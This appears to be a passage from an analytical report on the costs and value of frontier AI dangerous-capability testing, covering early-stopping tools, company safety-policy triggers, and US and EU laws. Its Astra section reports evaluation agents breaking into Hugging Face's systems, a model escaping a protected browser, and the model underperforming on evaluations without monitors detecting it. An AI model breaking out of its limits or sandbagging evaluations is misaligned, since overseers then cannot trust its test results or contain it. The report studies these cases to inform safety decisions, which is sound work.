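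Its US counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, but the Senate's spending bill was still a committee draft on November 12, 2026.

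METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. Its spending was little more than the $7.4 million that the developer in the example should spend on testing one model. METR's evaluations would cost someone else more, because AI companies give METR free tokens and model access. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives some idea of what an independent group pays for computing, listing a $600,000 grant in July 2026 for Epoch's compute budget alone.

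These totals are hard to compare. AISI also does research and awards grants, and its £66 million may not cover its priority access to public supercomputers. METR's figure is two years old. Dividing any of the budgets by the number of models tested would not give the price of an evaluation.

Going by the running example, spending $89 million a year on testing would pay for itself if it provided information worth $27.2 million for each of four releases.

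### Ending a run early

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times a model will attempt each task. Some of those attempts are wasted, because a model that has failed an easy question nine times will probably fail it a tenth time. Pilditch, who works at AISI, built a free tool called optstop that ends parts of an evaluation once more attempts would add little precision. It works as follows:

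1. The evaluator shuffles the tasks, so that the early results don't all come from easy ones, and groups the results, usually by model and benchmark.
2. After each attempt, optstop updates a credible interval for the model's success rate on that task. A 97% credible interval is a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and the statistical assumptions. When the interval is narrow enough, optstop ends the attempts at that task.
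3. From time to time, optstop also estimates the average success rate for the whole group. Its statistical model allows some tasks to be harder than others, but uses the results on all of them to steady the estimate for each. Under the precision rule, the group's run ends when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide.
4. If the interval is wider than that, optstop fits a straight line to its recent widths. Under the stabilization rule, the run ends when the line is almost flat and shows no sign of getting steeper, because more attempts would barely narrow the interval.
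5. If neither rule applies, the run continues to its planned end.

A long series of failures can make an estimate look precise before the model has had a fair chance to succeed. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the precision rule, so the actual width must be less than 1 percentage point. It also makes the stabilization rule five times as strict.

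In a simplified case where attempts are independent and every success rate is equally plausible at the start, about 70 failures in a row narrow the interval for the success rate to 5 percentage points, and about 350 narrow it to 1. Longer testing is also more likely to catch a rare success, which may be the most important result of the evaluation if the capability is dangerous. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of failing all of the first 70 attempts but only a 3% chance of failing all 350.

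Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped them, so Pilditch could compare the shortened results with the full ones. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. It would have changed the average score by 0.6 points out of 100, and by 2.2 at most.

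The savings may be smaller for tests of dangerous capabilities. Pilditch used public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and the pass-or-fail runs used old models. Even the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, although Pilditch checked it separately. An evaluation with only two or three planned attempts per task has far fewer to cut. AISI argues, however, that cutting even a few attempts can save a lot when each one is long and expensive.

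The optstop tool reduces the number of attempts without shortening them, so evaluators can spend the savings on better elicitation. If it cuts 2,000 attempts to 400, they can give each remaining attempt five times as many tokens at no extra cost. This may be the best use of the money when testing for dangerous capabilities, because many models in McFadyen and colleagues' hacking tests were still improving when they reached their token limit.

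Cheaper attempts also change the best budget. If the developer spent its whole budget on attempts and each attempt cost 57% less, the best budget would fall from $7.4 million to $4.3 million, and sensitivity would still rise from 82% to 87%.

### Stopping when the decision is settled

Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop testing when an estimate is precise, like optstop's, from rules that stop when the evidence is strong enough to choose between alternatives. The first kind suits an evaluator who wants to describe a model, while the second suits a developer with a tripwire, who may not need a precise estimate.

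Suppose the tripwire is a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds twice in its first 20 attempts, the probability that its true rate is above 50% is about 1 in 9,000, so the developer can stop testing. A developer who instead tested until the rate was known to within 2.5 points either way would need almost 700 attempts. If the model's success rate were 48%, that developer would stop after about 1,900 attempts with an interval of 45.5% to 50.5%, and still wouldn't know whether the model had crossed the tripwire.

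More attempts could settle that question but may not be worth the cost. If a model that succeeds 51% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that succeeds 48% of the time, the developer loses little by guessing wrong. The developer should stop testing when further tests would cost more than their EVSI.

A simple stopping rule for a series of whole tests is to buy another only while the probability of danger is inside the testing interval. Suppose the developer has a prior of 5% and can repeatedly buy tests as good as the original one, with independent errors, for $2 million each. The interval runs from 0.45% to 9.9%.

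| Results so far | Probability of danger | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Test |
| One flag | 30% | Escalate |
| One pass | 1.2% | Test again |
| Two passes | 0.26% | Release |

One more attempt at one task will almost never change the developer's decision, but a hundred more might. A developer that judges further testing by the next attempt alone may therefore stop when a larger batch would be well worth the cost.

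### Which tests to buy

The same reasoning can guide a choice among many tests. For each candidate, the evaluator can estimate how much EVSI it would add beyond the tests already chosen, multiply that by the number of releases it would inform, and divide by its cost. The evaluator then buys the test with the highest ratio and repeats the calculation for the rest, stopping when no remaining test would add more value than it costs.

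A candidate test has to be able to change a decision. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this standard to companies that want to try out AI systems. A pilot whose EVSI is below its cost gets no funding unless its sponsors state another reason for it. A pilot that records a system's errors but not its financial benefits has no value for a decision that depends only on the benefits.

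The most accurate test available may add little to one the developer already has. Suppose the developer has bought the original test and can add one of two others. Assume both wrongly flag the same harmless models as the original, so neither adds false alarms. A set of written questions catches 80% of dangerous models but only 20% of those the original test misses. A hands-on exercise catches 60% of dangerous models and the same share of those the original test misses. Alone, the questions are worth $26.3 million and the exercise $18.5 million. Added to the original test, the questions are worth only $1.6 million and the exercise $4.7 million, before subtracting the cost of the added test.

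Choosing tests one at a time can miss tests that are worthless separately but valuable together. At a prior probability of danger of 5%, the $2 million test with 44% sensitivity is worth nothing. Two such tests with independent errors are together worth $7.7 million, because passing both lowers the probability of danger to 2.0%, just low enough for release. When no single test looks worthwhile, evaluators should also consider pairs and larger combinations.

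Tests that can be used for several models or by several developers should get much larger budgets. Suppose most of the cost goes into building a test, and running it again costs almost nothing. If five developers with models like the one in the example share a test, they should spend $12.2 million on it, or $2.4 million each. Their combined net gain is then $135.8 million, compared with $99.1 million if each builds its own.

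Sharing a test can also make it worthwhile when no developer would buy it alone. At a prior of 0.5%, a single developer should release without testing, but five such developers should together spend $8 million on a test, for a net gain of $8 million. They would still have to decide how to split the cost. The gain shrinks if sharing the test leaks its questions into training data, or if the test has a blind spot, because all five developers rely on it.

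For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of companies much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its release. Periodic assessments also aren't tied to release dates, so they need not delay a release.

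### Many cheap tests or a few expensive ones

AISI's early plan was to use cheap tests widely and expensive ones selectively. Automated tests would cover many dangers quickly, and a worrying or surprising result would lead to a closer study with some expert involvement. Full red-teaming and trials with people would follow only if the model showed a large jump in ability or the closer study raised concerns.

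Suppose an evaluator has $10 million to test 20 models, each with the running example's prior and stakes, and the harm from each model is separate. It can give five models the original $2 million test, which is worth $131.5 million in total before costs. Or it can screen all 20 with the $100,000 set of questions described earlier, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Escalating whenever the screen flags a model is worth $349 million. The remaining $8 million pays for the $2 million test on four flagged models, which adds about $100 million by avoiding false alarms.

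Broad screening is clearly better here because even a crude test is much better than none for the 15 models that would otherwise go untested. But a screen with a false alarm rate of 80% flags nearly everything, so it is worth nothing on its own. The evaluator could still use it to choose four models for the expensive test, but skipping the screen and giving five models the expensive test would be slightly better.

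An expensive trial can be worth more than its cost even if its results come too late for the model it tested, because it can improve the cheap tests used on later models. AISI uses studies with people to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that level with automated tests. If a trial helped reduce the screen's false alarm rate from 40% to 30% without losing sensitivity, it would be worth $4.9 million per model, or $98 million for all 20.

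Dangerous models that the screen misses are harder to notice, because they never reach the expensive test. AISI considers it an open question how often its quick tests give false reassurance. Evaluators could investigate by giving the expensive test to a few models that pass the screen. If the screen catches 95% of dangerous models, a model that passes has only a 0.17% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify spending another $2 million on the expensive test. If the screen catches only half, the chance is 1.7% and the expensive test is worth about $21 million. Even a one-in-five chance that the screen is that weak is enough to justify the expensive test for a model that has passed.

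## The triggers in company safety policies and in law

The developer in the running example can calculate the probability of danger at which to act. Real developers follow published safety policies and a few laws, which describe in words how to respond to different kinds of evidence. None of the policies or laws discussed here gives a probability of danger that would trigger escalation, but the formulas show what their wording implies. The calculations still use illustrative numbers.

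### How sure a company has to be

Some policies call for escalation when a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, so the company acts even if the probability of danger is low. A company could also wait for strong evidence of the capability and act only when that probability is high. The action threshold is C/B, where C is the cost of escalating and B is the harm it prevents, so each standard suits a different ratio of the two. The probabilities below are one plausible reading of these phrases.

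| Standard of proof | Escalate when danger is more probable than | Ratio of C to B that justifies it | Preventable harm (B) if C is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule it out (strict reading) | 1% | 1 to 100 | $5 billion |
| Cannot rule it out (loose reading) | 5% | 1 to 20 | $1 billion |
| More likely than not | 50% | 1 to 2 | $100 million |
| Strong evidence | 90% | 9 to 10 | $56 million |

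Waiting for strong evidence is right only if escalating would do nearly as much harm as it would prevent. That might be true of withdrawing a very popular model over a modest danger, but it is hard to believe when escalating could prevent the catastrophes these policies cover.

The wait could also be long. In the running example, one flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to 14%, two independent flags raise it to 57%, and three raise it to 91%. A developer who required a 90% probability of danger before withholding the model would still release it after two flags, with an expected loss of $1.1 billion.

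A developer can also ask for too much proof of safety. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would mean escalating for every model, as under the strongest form of the precautionary principle. Even a 0.1% standard would require three passes in a row to avoid escalation. If the developer can run only one test, that test is worthless under either a 90% or a 0.1% standard, because no result would change the decision. Any standard between 0.45% and 14% leads to the same decisions as the correct 2.5%, so a policy can be useful without a precise number.

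### What counts as a signal, and what follows

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lists four capability thresholds. A model reaches one if it could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, sabotage organizations that rely on it heavily, or automate research in fields such as AI.

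Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses one of these thresholds make "a strong argument" that the risk of catastrophe remains low. The developer then needs strong evidence of safety, so this is in effect a "cannot rule out" standard. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone, because competitors might not follow. It plans to keep its existing protections against known weapons and to publish a risk report every three to six months. It commits to delaying development as needed in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the AI research threshold:

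- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

These conditions require strong proof about competitors, which can greatly reduce the value of a danger signal. Suppose a developer can respond only by delaying, and its conditions for delay are met one time in ten, whether or not the model is dangerous. The test in the running example is then worth $2.6 million instead of $26.3 million, barely more than its price. However, Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

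Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models. A Critical Capability Level is an ability that could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. The alert threshold described earlier gives warning before a model reaches that level. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One of them covers models that can evade basic oversight, and applies when, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

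After an alert, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually with stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from that level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the old threshold was too low, but it also lets the people who receive an inconvenient alert dismiss it by deciding that the threshold was wrong. Google can put a model at a critical level on general release only after it has reviewed a written safety case and found the remaining risk "acceptable", which it does not define numerically.

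Google does compare C with B in words. For models that could greatly help cyberattackers, it thinks very strict security against theft is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defenses and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

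OpenAI sets scores in advance on automated tests to indicate that a model may have reached a given capability level. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper study, but company leaders make the final decision. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified the safeguards required. It also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has. Preparing safeguards is less disruptive than halting development, so it makes sense to start preparing when the probability of crossing the threshold is lower.

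| Company | Signal | Standard of proof | Response | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of four abilities | Judgment, with a strong argument for safety as the ideal | Safeguards and risk reports, with delay only under certain conditions | None |
| Google | Alert threshold, then a tracked or critical level | The model may reach the critical level before the next assessment | Response plan, and release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | None |
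| OpenAI | Preset test scores and other evidence | Judgment on all the evidence | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | None |

### Triggers for faster AI research

All three companies have a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research, but the triggers would go off at very different times. Anthropic's applies if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, and AI research tools are a plausible main cause. The earlier rate is that of the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

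Google's first trigger requires that AI has already been used to speed up progress substantially. OpenAI's leading indicator for its Critical level is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

If "several months" means three, OpenAI's lagging indicator would be met only after the company had made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. By then, a 9.5-month buffer like the one calculated earlier for safeguards that take six months to build would already be used up. Requiring sustained acceleration reduces false alarms, but a developer that wants time to prepare has to act on a forecast.

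### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before determining that the model required them. In the company's trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon, participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the dangerous capability for every earlier model, but concluded that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

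Anthropic's policy at the time favored this decision. In October 2024 the company had replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it moved to stricter safeguards.

The earlier estimates suggest that the precaution was easy to justify. Filters on a model that costs $100 million a year to run might cost about $49 million over two years, while Righetti put the yearly harm from AI-assisted epidemics at about $100 billion. Even if one company's safeguards prevented only 1% of one year's harm, p* would be about 5%. Hong and colleagues' later laboratory trial doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect and the decision didn't require certainty that the model was dangerous.

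Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger comes mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and much less from employees stealing the weights. This is a reasonable argument that protecting against such insiders would prevent little harm. But a company that can change the required response just before it is due could also do so for worse reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

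### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI had already suffered a serious security incident when it began to worry about Astra, its next model. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading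 AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

Some work continued under the new controls, so this was a partial response to an uncertain signal. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also described a monitoring rule with its own "cannot rule out" standard. If an alert suggests that an AI system has broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

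OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

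OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on September 3 and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits also block some legitimate network defense work.

If OpenAI had waited for strong evidence, it would have begun the additional safeguards for Astra up to 25 days later. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Suppose this costs $200 million a year, and that the 27 days between the first announcement and the release cost users another $450 million. At a 5% probability that Astra was Critical, spending $650 million would be worthwhile only if B was at least $13 billion. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the safeguards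 would have to cut the chance by 6.5 percentage points if the model was Critical, which is a lot to expect. At a 50% probability, a cut of 0.65 points would be enough. The argument for acting early was therefore much stronger if OpenAI's early results already made the Critical level fairly likely, but the company has not published the probability it had in mind.

The case also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the 2025 version was still in force when Astra reached it. OpenAI worked out the stronger requirements during Astra's development and itself judged that it had met them. It has promised to revise the framework.

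The release did not end the uncertainty either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Astra showed fewer signs of misbehavior than its predecessor in ordinary tests, but passing a future evaluation is less reassuring if the model can hide its abilities.

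### Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

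Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, which would give less reason to expect acceleration. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

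*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it told them that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the November 10 statement, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

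METR also independently assessed how much AI research was accelerating at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.

If that estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, there is an even chance that the pace had at least doubled. Anthropic's threshold uses a different baseline and also requires AI to be a plausible main cause, so the probability that the company had crossed it is not quite the same. But at even odds, any response is worthwhile if its downsides are less than half the harm it would prevent. A developer who waited until the doubling was beyond doubt would need a reason to think its response had extremely large downsides.

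Anthropic's policy attaches a fairly mild response to the threshold. The company plans ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development, and regular tests of how its models behave. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. The policy requires a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. Such mild measures justify a low standard of proof, so it was reasonable to treat the threshold as met on expectation. That decision provides much less evidence of how Anthropic would treat a signal that called for a long delay.

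### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Lawmakers have mostly let companies set their own triggers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their own capability thresholds, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state.

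New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and removed the prohibition. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

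California considered a similar prohibition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Restoring that prohibition would directly strengthen SB 53 by giving the state its own trigger. A smaller change may come through SB 53, which requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting in 2027, to the definitions of the models and developers it covers.

Under one well-known legal test, "unreasonable risk" is almost identical to the action threshold. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident times the resulting loss. In the running example, releasing the model without safeguards would be unreasonable if p were above 2.5%, because $50 million would then be less than p × $2 billion. A court need not use this test, and one that did would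 have to estimate the cost, the probability and the loss.

The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic" risks, which include serious damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define their own risk tiers, add a safety margin, and agree to go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable. The Code also asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. This comes closer than the American laws to requiring a value for p × B, but companies may give their estimates in words.

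| Law or code | Serious harm | Who sets the trigger | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The developer | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's definition | The developer | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Four kinds of large-scale risk, with no minimum loss | The developer, with a safety margin | Required as an estimate, but not as a number |

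The definition of harm should affect the standard of proof. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster just large enough to meet the definition, and escalation costs $50 million. Under California's $1 billion threshold, B is $200 million and p* is 25%. For a disaster costing $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, B is $40 billion and p* is about 0.1%. A company that reserves its policy for the worst disasters should therefore act on weaker evidence that a model could cause one.

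SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This discourages precise commitments, because a promise to halt at a given score is easier to break than a promise to reduce risk sufficiently. The enforceable document may also not be the company's main safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it complies with the California and European rules, and Anthropic also handles such requirements in separate documents.

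### Computing power as a first screen

The laws do set one kind of fixed threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training. California's and New York's laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this.

A compute threshold is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, but a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, at almost no cost. The threshold works like the cheap screens described earlier. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 1,000 new models, four of which are dangerous. The average probability of danger is 0.4%, just below the testing interval, so testing every model with the running example's $2 million test would cost more than it is worth. Now suppose 50 of the models, including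 three of the dangerous ones, are above a compute threshold.

| Group | Models | Dangerous | Probability of danger | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute threshold | 50 | 3 | 6% | Test |
| Below it | 950 | 1 | 0.1% | Release without testing |

Testing only the 50 large models reduces expected losses by $4.3 billion compared with releasing everything. The screen achieves this by selecting a group that is small enough to test and in which the danger is concentrated.

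The screen gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic illustrates its research threshold with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 two years later. If only one of the four dangerous models were still above the threshold, testing the 50 large models would save just $1.2 billion. The other three would be among the 950 small models, whose average probability of danger would still be too low to justify testing.

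Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but would also flag many harmless ones. A regulator could instead add other signals that are easy to collect, such as scores on general benchmarks. Either way, the regulator should use compute only to decide which models to test. In this example, only 6% of the 50 flagged models are dangerous, so escalating without testing would be wrong for 47 of them.

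### Written triggers or judgment

Anthropic's policy used to rely much more on fixed rules. The first version, from 2023, specified tests, a sixfold buffer in computing power and a new evaluation every three months. In 2024 Anthropic replaced much of this with general requirements. It argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Frequent deadlines had also rushed its teams' evaluations. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for future levels of ability because it had found such lists too rigid.

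Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but by 2024 the company no longer thought the original level of that ability was dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI's work on Astra shows how quickly a written test can become outdated. A tripwire on the public cybersecurity test would have gone off at a score of 100%, but the company could not tell how much of the score came from answers the model had already seen.

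Critics object that flexible standards commit a company to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any dangerous capability at any level, so it doesn't specify what High safeguards must achieve. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing for investors downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

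Fixed rules also make failures visible. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had left out some basic elicitation techniques, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility. But it could list these failures so precisely only because it had committed to specific requirements, such as a deadline, rather than just to using good judgment.

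In the running example, having managers review every alarm improves on a fixed trigger only if they cancel few of the justified ones. Cancelling half of the false alarms saves $2.5 million on average, but if managers also cancel more than about 8% of the justified alarms, the additional harm outweighs the saving. Even if they cancelled every false alarm, that limit would rise to only about 16%. Managers under pressure to release a model could easily exceed it.

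Judgment is safer when managers must act on every alarm but may also escalate when a model passes the test. If they catch half of the dangerous models that the test missed and wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones that passed, the developer gains another $1.7 million. In May 2025, August 2026 and November 2026, the companies used judgment cautiously, acting or declaring a threshold met before they had conclusive evidence. But these cases may not be typical, because a company has much less reason to publicize a decision to dismiss a warning.

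A company could specify in writing a test result that always triggers escalation and still let its staff act on weaker evidence. It would also need an independent body to approve any change to the trigger, and a date on which the trigger expires unless renewed. Without an expiry date, the company would have to keep escalating even once every new model set off the trigger and the result no longer carried any information.

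## Why developers and regulators value the same signal differently

So far, the developer in the running example has counted every dollar of harm as its own loss. A real developer would lose much less than society if its model caused a catastrophe, so it can have sound commercial reasons to ignore a warning that society would want it to act on. The numbers added here are still illustrative.

### Harm that falls on others

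Suppose the developer bears only 10% of the preventable harm, or $200 million out of $2 billion. It still pays the full $50 million to escalate, so its own action threshold is:

p* = $50 million / $200 million = 25%

A flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to 14%, which is above society's threshold, still 2.5%. At 14%, releasing the model costs the developer $28 million on average. That is less than the cost of escalating, so the developer releases the model whatever the test shows. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, although it is worth $26.3 million to society.

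A share this small is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Bankruptcy also limits the share. If the $2 billion reflects a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, and the company can pay at most $1 billion, it bears 10% of the harm however strict the law is. But a company's leaders may care about the victims regardless of liability, which raises the share by an amount outsiders can't measure.

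*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar result for firms that deploy AI and risk a security breach. When outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the best choice for society is the one the firm would make if its own losses were 1 + e times as large. The 10% case corresponds to e = 9. A firm that ignores outsiders' losses never deploys less AI than is best for society, and may deploy more.

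| Share of the harm that the developer bears | Its action threshold | Value of the test to the developer (EVSI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 12.5% | $0.7 million |
| 25% | 10% | $2.3 million |
| 50% | 5% | $10.3 million |
| 100% | 2.5% | $26.3 million |

The developer starts to act on flags when it bears about 18% of the harm, and it will pay $2 million for the test when it bears about 24%. Above that share, it does what society would want with this test, so the law doesn't have to make it bear all of the harm.

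### What a rival changes

Now suppose a rival is about to release a similar model. If the developer escalates, half of the attackers switch to the rival's model, so escalation prevents only $1 billion of harm. Ordinary users can switch too, which halves the cost to society, to $25 million. But the developer's cost rises to perhaps $75 million, because some of those customers won't come back. Their lost business isn't a cost to society, since the rival gains it.

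| Whose losses count | Action threshold without a rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Society's | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The developer's, if it bears all the harm | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| The developer's, if it bears 10% of the harm | 25% | 75% |

Competition triples the developer's threshold and the harm to others multiplies it by ten, so together they raise it by a factor of 30. With a threshold of 75%, the developer would need three independent flags before escalating.

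If every attacker could switch to the rival's model, escalation would prevent nothing, so no probability of danger would justify it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that, in a race to build artificial general intelligence, the risk of a catastrophe that hits every competitor, whoever wins, does not affect when each one decides to move.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the two effects might be. In its model, three labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Gan calculates a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a lab accepts the delay.

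| | Hurdle for one more month of delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs, set to maximize their joint profit | 0.25% | 6% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 12% |
| Labs compete for the prize, but each counts all the risk its research adds | 2.75% | 33% |
| Labs compete, and each counts a third of that risk | 8.3% | 75% |

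The effects multiply here too. The competing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while the common rule would extend it to 69 months. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the competition until the model reproduced an assumed speed.

Competing firms can still hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though each firm cares only about its own profits. If real companies behave like this, a warning that convinces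 both of them is worth much more than one that convinces only the company that ran the test.

### Anthropic's case against acting alone

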